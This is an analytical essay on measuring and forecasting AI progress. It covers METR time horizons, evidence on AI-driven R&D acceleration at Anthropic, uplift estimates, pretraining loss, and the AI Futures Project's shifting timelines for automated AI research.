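The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, between the fast rate of 3.6 months and the slow rate of seven months on METR's own tasks. By this measure, OpenAI's records show a similar pace of progress to the benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew, but that estimate is much less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data.

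### Whether benchmark horizons overstate real work

Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with company data is a more direct challenge. Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success and got 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's original scenario, had horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

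Naam argues that the gap exists because benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. Several other differences could also contribute, and Naam responds to some of these in an addendum to the post.

The ratios of 133 and 177 are high partly because they compare the best models anywhere with the ones used inside OpenAI and Google. When Naam used the ECI scores of the companies' own models, the ratios fell by roughly a factor of four, to 33 and 41.

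Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, perhaps because the idea doesn't work or the agent lacks access to something it needs. Even a small share of impossible tasks can shorten the 80% horizon surprisingly sharply. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on tasks that can be done. If 15% of the tasks it receives are impossible, it has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and on the same curve it can do that only for tasks of up to 24 minutes. If 19% are impossible, the 80% horizon drops below four minutes, about 1/32 of the original two hours. Impossible tasks could therefore produce almost the whole 33-fold gap without any weakness in the agent.

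Impossible tasks have much less effect at 50%, where the same 19% would shorten the horizon only from ten hours to just under six. The gap at 50% is also smaller to begin with. The 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon on METR's tasks and about eight times in the rough fit to OpenAI's data, so a ratio of 33 at 80% corresponds to roughly 16 to 24 at 50%. Allowing for impossible tasks would reduce that to about 9 to 14.

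The rest of the gap could come from differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated the time for a researcher who already knows the code, it would give the same task a much shorter length than METR does. Task selection probably makes the gap look smaller than it is for research as a whole, because researchers who delegate what agents do well make the internal horizon look longer.

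A narrower form of Naam's argument still holds despite these objections. If an agent has a ten-hour horizon on a benchmark, a company cannot necessarily give it work that takes an experienced employee ten hours. The agent's horizon on company work may well be ten times shorter. If that factor stays constant, agents will reach any given horizon on company work 3.3 doublings later than on the benchmark, which is one year at METR's fast rate and almost two at the slow one.

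Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A constant share of impossible tasks cannot explain the slow growth, since it would shorten the horizon by about the same factor each month. Still, four months is a short period, researchers may have been delegating harder work, and the 50% horizon seems to have grown at a normal pace.

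Anthropic is missing from the comparison because it has not published similar data, and its agents may do better. Tom's Hardware reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. That figure can't be converted into a time horizon without the lengths of the tasks.

### Code, surveys and a disputed threshold at Anthropic

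Anthropic's best-known internal figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. The paper adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For example, if agents write twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose, eight times as much code would represent only about four times as much work.

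Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he tested give a researcher uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

Staff surveys give higher numbers but are weaker evidence. An earlier Anthropic survey produced an estimate of about a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned this estimate and asked Anthropic to publish the survey questions and how long people spent answering them. METR (2026) criticised another Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing. Such surveys call for caution because participants in METR's first developer trial wrongly thought AI had made them faster.

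Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the size of the speed-up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the threshold is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before because its task-based evaluations had begun to saturate.

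According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the August report came closer to the threshold of two, with a central estimate just below it. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, so the date assigned to this milestone depends mostly on who interprets the evidence.

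### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had seen the private report as part of an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

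The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the rates as 15 points a year in the earlier period and 29 in the later one.

The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the data the right way. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace.

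When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. METR also mentions that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Epoch's data gives some support to this last possibility. Ho and colleagues found that progress across the industry sped up after April 2024, to the equivalent of about 16 to 20 points a year on Epoch's published scale. If Anthropic's points are the same size, its 29 points a year is only 1.4 to 1.8 times that pace.

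Progress on public measures had sped up before this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That change in how companies build models didn't require AI to do any research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that the feedback loop has begun.

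METR guesses that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration in AI progress, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

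METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the estimate covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, makes the same point about messier work. The controlled tests give good reason to expect slower progress on such work.

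Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying that its release could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

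Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. The 80% figure is best treated as the opinion of well-informed people, which is stronger evidence than a company's statement about itself but weaker than a measurement.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

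If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because research labour is only one of the inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, puts the increase at about tenfold, using a four-step calculation.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | AI has roughly doubled it | 2 times |
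| Better algorithms | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2–3 times |
| Research labour | Labour and computing power for experiments matter equally | 4–9 times |
| Labour today | Good ideas have become harder to find | About 10 times |

The first step treats the whole acceleration as real and mostly due to AI.

The second assumes that better algorithms supplied all the extra growth in effective compute. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of earlier progress, and training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the total growth rate. That is 3 times as fast if the share is one-half and 2.5 times if it is two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller, or AI may have caused less of it.

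In the third step, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics in which output depends on each input raised to a power. With equal powers of one-half, progress in algorithms is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute follows its old path, then tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times.

The last step accounts for the easiest discoveries running out. Growth in staff and computing power used to make up for this. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the pace. Cotra thinks the required uplift may reach about ten after several months of this, though she finds much higher or lower figures plausible.

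Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside the company. Ten times as many employees would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would get in one another's way. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelvefold, close to her estimate, but for reasons METR has given, people's estimates of their own productivity are poor evidence.

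The result depends heavily on the first step. If 80% of the extra speed in METR's estimate of 1.9 is due to AI, then without AI progress would have been about 1.18 times the old pace. Applying Cotra's second and third steps then gives a labour uplift of 3.4 to 4.2. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives only 2.0 to 2.4. The fourth step would raise both ranges, but neither gets near ten without a large allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

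The assumption about experiments is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. His model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only three times the labour if experiment compute also triples. On this basis Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because compute for experiments can grow faster than compute for training a finished model. But Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of what the company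 did.

Extra labour may not replace experiments as easily as either formula implies. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, researchers who think ten times faster will mostly wait for results. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that a doubling of progress, mainly from extra labour, rules out the strongest versions of this view. He adds that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, and that progress sped up partly because it became easier as reinforcement learning began to produce results. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute rose along with labour, the doubling is weaker evidence against bottlenecks than Davidson suggests.

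By Amdahl's law, a tenfold uplift would also mean that AI had taken over tasks that used to fill at least 90% of researchers' time. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI cannot yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of training, or with the weak research judgement seen in outside tests. A threefold to fivefold uplift fits the public evidence better. Even that would be a large change in the process behind the benchmark trends, and far more than some specialists had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that progress would speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

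### Pretraining loss as a yardstick

The Epoch index and similar measures test finished models on tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports a more basic measure, the pretraining loss of its models. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options.

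Pretraining loss normally falls more and more slowly. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about the same fraction of the loss that a better model could avoid. If that fraction is 10%, that loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. But in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

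Loss has advantages over benchmarks. It requires no expert graders or records of how long tasks take people, and it doesn't saturate when models reach human level. But OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which is a narrow kind of text. If the sample includes recent code that AI wrote, the text may have become easier for models to predict.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, with perplexity as a possible measure, The Next Web reported. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes Anthropic's own figures. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also argued that limits based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning,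 which can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity.

The last two objections apply mainly to using perplexity as a legal or voluntary limit. Companies had little reason to game perplexity before anyone proposed such a limit, so these objections cast little doubt on OpenAI's record up to November. Kaplan's first objection matters more for forecasting. The combined benchmark indices show no matching break, so much faster progress at prediction has evidently not brought an equal increase in measured ability.

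The loss could still matter for research judgement, which those indices hardly cover. Greenblatt's guess that pretraining improves relatively slowly was one reason to expect judgement to fall further behind, and a lasting acceleration in pretraining would weaken that argument. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on its cause, and AI's own discoveries may not have been the main cause so far. OpenAI writes that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which implies that these advances had not yet begun when the loss started to fall faster.

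## From a trend to a date for automated AI research

Turning a trend into a forecast requires choosing an end point and deciding how the trend will change before reaching it. The AI Futures Project has documented its attempts to do this in unusual detail, publishing its models, many of its inputs and the reasons for its revisions since April 2025. Its members' central estimates of the date have moved several years later and then several years earlier, and some of the largest shifts came from changes to the models rather than from new evidence about AI.

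### Benchmarks and gaps

The group's scenario *AI 2027* came with a forecast in which Lifland and Jurkovic tried to date the first "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the later Automated Coder. To reach it, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

The method Lifland trusted most, benchmarks and gaps, starts with the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve with eight hours per task. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They then listed what an AI scoring 1.5 would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company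 FutureSearch did the same.

| What the AI must also be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete month-long tasks 80% of the time | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from vague instructions, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
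| Reach the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Overcome unforeseen obstacles | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total months | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters had good trend data only for task length and for cost and speed. The other gaps make up 41% of Lifland's total and 65% of FutureSearch's. The gap for work without ready-made tests matters most, because the controlled tests found AI weakest where nobody can check success quickly. Jurkovic estimated this gap from the benefit of letting an AI keep the best of several scored attempts, which was equal to four to eight months of progress. That benefit seemed to be about a third of the gap, which gives 12 to 24 months, and practice on long projects would already have closed half of that, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic nevertheless entered a median of 3 months, with a range from two weeks to 18 months, partly because training on easily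 checked tasks might carry over to other work.

The date for RE-Bench also rests on less data than it seems to. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to past scores and got saturation in 2026, but they had to assume the curve's ceiling, which they put at about 2.0. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead and got a curve that had already almost levelled off. Titotal also found that the simulation used date ranges the forecasters had chosen themselves, and never used the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

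Lifland replied that a ceiling near current scores made no sense, because reference solutions already scored 1.0. He added that forecasters should adjust a fit when they know something it leaves out. He is right about the ceiling. But if forecasters adjust the fit this way, the starting date is a judgement informed by the benchmark, and the benchmark contributes much less to the forecast than you would expect from the method's name.

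Finally, the method accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast and that algorithms supplied half of all progress, so the overall pace would rise to (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times that of 2024. The simulation raises the pace gradually as AI closes the gaps. According to titotal, Lifland's median would have been four years later without this feedback.

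The simulations gave medians of 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. A month later, in May 2025, Lifland corrected several parts of the model, and his median moved to March 2030, though AI had not changed noticeably in that time. The largest correction, which allowed for discoveries getting harder to make, shifted the median by eight months.

### How long a time horizon is enough

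Lifland and Jurkovic also tried a simpler method, extending METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic put that horizon at 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland put it at ten years. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

Ten years is 80 times as long as 1.5 months, a difference of log₂(80) ≈ 6.3 doublings. The trend reaches these two end points about 23 months apart if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 44 months apart if it doubles every seven. Two forecasters who agree on all of METR's measurements can therefore predict dates two to four years apart if they choose different end points.

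Lifland chose such a long horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR does not time the best engineers on them. He thought a six-month horizon would be enough on a company's actual tasks, timed with its best people. He was also very unsure of the horizon needed on METR's tasks, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. That range spans almost 14 doublings, or four to eight years of progress at the two rates.

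### Growth faster than exponential

The two forecasters gave a 40–45% probability to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how this growth changes the date when the calculation starts in March 2025 and leaves out the allowances for cost and for AI's help with research.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
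|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10.0 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Faster growth brings the dates forward and cuts the disagreement from 28 months to under eight. As with the gaps between game wins, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Any number of doublings therefore takes less than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, and the curve reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028. The choice of curve largely determines the answer in a model like this. Titotal pointed out that a forecaster could start from a horizon of one nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

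There are reasons to expect some growth of this kind. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that people need to learn less to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. The trend may also have to steepen eventually if AI is to beat people at tasks of every length. Ryan Greenblatt's experience with very large software projects, where most mistakes only caused delays because tests caught them, is some evidence that the trend steepens on easily checked work. Titotal doubted that it does so in general, because an amateur can get through a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job takes experience, and AI has far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

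Even if growth is faster than exponential, the data do not show which curve it follows. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's measurements, and both fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six plausibly defensible curves. The earliest reached Jurkovic's end point in mid-2026, and at least one never reached it.

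Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of the criticism and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for faster growth and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent their model. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's corrected models still put the probability at roughly 25–40%, and he thought it would stay above 10% even without any built-in acceleration of the time horizon. He also argued that a forecast must include important factors that nobody has data on, because leaving them out is also an assumption.

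Later measurements fall between METR's original trend and the fastest curves. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, the 50% horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly three or four hours. A doubling time of seven months would have given an 80% horizon of about one hour by then, and a doubling time of 3.6 months a little over three. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the curve with Jurkovic's median inputs and faster-than-exponential growth was clearly much too fast, since it should have reached a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026.

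### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a new model that the group published in December 2025. Its main quantity is effective compute. The model projects how much computing power and how many researchers the leading company will have, adds the work of AI agents to that of human coders, and estimates how much research they can do with the computing power available for experiments. That research improves algorithms and so raises effective compute, which makes the agents better at coding and at choosing experiments. The improved agents then do more of the research, and the cycle repeats.

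The model still needed an end point, so it used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. This left the disagreement over the necessary horizon unresolved. Forecasting the step from there to a Superhuman AI Researcher requires an estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves, which the group based on how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various other measures. In the studies of images and games, such crossings took anywhere from three years to about fifty, so the historical record constrains this part of the forecast only very loosely.

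With median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old time-horizon model to December 2031 in the new one. Only about 0.6 years of that delay came from new measurements, which showed 80% horizons growing more slowly than the group expected. About two years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower projected growth in staff and computing power added about a year, and treating computing power for experiments as a separate input added about another year.

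The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, which included faster-than-exponential growth, the model predicted an Automated Coder in 2029. Assuming a constant doubling time instead moved the date to 2034, but setting that doubling time to about four months, close to the recent trend, moved it back to 2030.

Three months later the medians moved earlier, this time mostly because of data. In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project cited METR's revised tasks, results for new models and the rapid spread of coding agents. Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes log₂(3) ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so his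 new judgement about the end point accounts for a substantial part of the shift.

### Uplift as the anchor

By the summer of 2026 the group wanted an end point that was easier to define, so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) switched their main anchor to coding uplift at AI companies. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference.

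Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The number of doublings needed is

log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = log₂(19) ≈ 4.25.

At five months each, these take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date |
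|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |

The choice of end point affects the forecast date far less here than in the time-horizon method. The median estimate of the necessary uplift in the full AI Futures Model is 32, and using that figure instead of 20 adds only about four months. In the time-horizon method, the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic changed the date by two to four years.

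The uncertainty is now about the start of the trend. Kokotajlo estimates current uplift at 2, which lies between the 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's developer trial, which probably underestimated the benefit, and the 4 from an Anthropic staff survey. The estimated growth rate relies heavily on such surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Over that period, uplift minus one doubled 3.6 times, or about once every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong model, the group estimated a doubling time of 3.5 months, and Kokotajlo lengthened this to five because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower.

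The group argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this would not distort the growth rate much unless the exaggeration had been increasing. However, even a small constant error can change the doubling time a lot when the first figure is close to 1. If every answer was 0.2 too high, uplift really rose from 1.05 to 3.8, and uplift minus one doubled almost six times instead of 3.6 times. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by much more than 0.2.

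The full model gives earlier dates than the simple calculation because it includes AI speeding up progress along the way. Kokotajlo's final median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. These dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption the group had not stated clearly before August.

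Kokotajlo checked the result against the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. If that continued, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift stood at only 17% of the predicted level. The uplift figure is awkward for Kokotajlo's group, which considers uplift the best anchor. However, revenue later overtook the scenario's figure, and the group had meanwhile lowered its estimate of uplift's starting level.

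### The November 2026 revision

METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts within days. In their November update, they calculated that, if METR was right, AI had progressed at about 1.7 times its historical pace, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that large by November.

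Using several methods, all the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

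| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth of uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
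| Keep only AI Futures Model runs that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which makes them conservative in one respect, but they also assume that the recent acceleration will last. For example, the straight-line extrapolation reaches 2027 without a feedback loop because the current pace is already fast enough, but METR would not be surprised if that pace were only 1.3 times the old one.

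The last method has a further weakness. If the August model was roughly right, the group should not have taken METR's estimate at face value. Suppose METR was four times as likely to report an acceleration of this size if it was real as if the true figure was lower. A prior probability of 4% then rises to only

(0.04 × 4)/(0.04 × 4 + 0.96) ≈ 14%.

To reach even odds, such a report would have to be 24 times as likely if the acceleration was real as if it was not. The group instead concluded that the August model was wrong, though it could not establish why. That makes it reasonable to give METR's estimate more weight, but it also weakens the case for February 2027, because that date comes from the few runs of the same model that happened to match the new figure. When the group also required the runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

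Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks earlier dates are broadly justified but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He adds that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move such dates dramatically. He also thinks many forecasters should have revised their views months earlier, because the companies had already described much of what METR found.

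### How the dates moved

The table shows the revisions side by side, combining the updates with the history in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates are medians, except in November 2026, when the group said only that the milestone would probably arrive that year.

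| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Change due to data | Change due to modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | First entry | First entry |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Weaker progress than some expected; METR's first developer trial | Corrections to the *AI 2027* model |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027* | AI Futures Model |
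| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First entry | First entry |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents | Minor |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Minor | Uplift and revenue as anchors |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | New extrapolations; filtered runs |

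The medians moved later in 2025, mainly because of modelling in Lifland's case, and earlier in 2026, mainly because of data. These causes overlap, since new data can prompt a forecaster to change an end point or abandon a model, as happened in April and November. The December 2025 figures for the Automated Coder come from the April update. The original post gave slightly later dates, 2030 for Kokotajlo and mid-2032 for Lifland.

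Kokotajlo's forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher best show the size of the swings, because the milestone stayed the same. His median was 2031 in December 2025, but eleven months later it was 2027. This change shows how much a single median can move when one influential report appears. It does not prove the earlier forecast unreasonable, because four years is well within the ranges that the group had published.

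Forecasts from an older family of models have also moved earlier. These models estimate how much computing power AGI needs from the amount the human brain uses. Davidson's version originally gave 2040, but the same method with newer data on computing power and algorithms gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Computing power for experiments

Some critics expect research to slow down once AI has automated coding, because researchers still have to run experiments. An experiment that needs a thousand processors for a week still needs them for a week, however quickly an agent writes the code. As coding gets faster, a company accumulates experiments that are coded but waiting for processors, and further gains in coding speed up research less and less. The AI Futures Model includes this effect.

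*AI 2027* replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. About half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and computing power stopped growing, AI would still progress at five times the old rate.

This arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold improvement in algorithms that the critics doubt. Cotra's formula gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so with experiment compute fixed, improving algorithms ten times as fast would take 10² = 100 times the labour. The version Tadepalli used gives labour somewhat more weight, which lowers this to about 66 times. Millions of copies of an AI might supply that much labour, but no amount would be enough if experiments are a strict bottleneck.

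Better research taste avoids part of the bottleneck, because a company learns more from each experiment. Lifland's median estimate is that the best researchers get four times as much from an experiment as typical ones. If so, AI with the best researchers' taste could make a typical team's experiments four times as valuable without more processors. The bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to large speed-ups from an Automated Coder than to those from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even then, acceleration might not sustain itself. If only taste improved after full automation, each doubling of uplift would take 20% longer than the last in the median run of the December 2025 model, though successive doublings would get faster in 38% of runs.

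Recent evidence gives the critics little support in the short term. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report includes the details of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot assess how strong this finding is.

Forecasting models can also omit delays that nobody has thought of. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms. Adding this delay made the fastest scenarios less likely. Halstead now allows a 25% chance that, because of similar omissions, it will take more than six months to get from an Automated Coder to an AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything.

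### Skills the inputs do not measure

Forecasters also disagree about how well benchmarks represent progress towards human-level AI, and new benchmark scores do little to settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* calls this a crucial difference between the timelines of Lifland and the company Mechanize.

Uplift improves on benchmarks by including anything that makes AI less useful to engineers in practice, but it mainly measures help with work that people still direct. Halstead worries that AI's reliability as a colleague, including its judgement about evidence and its willingness to do what people intend, may become the limiting factor. Past uplift already reflects weaknesses in reliability. But if reliability improves more slowly than technical skill, it will increasingly limit uplift, which will then fall below the exponential trend.

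Research taste is also hard to include. The August model for the Automated Coder did not use it as an input. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with verifiable answers. This is evidence for earlier dates, but it is weaker evidence about taste on the problems that matter most at AI companies, where checking an answer may require an expensive training run. Models newer than Opus 5 still showed weak research judgement in Epoch AI's own tests.

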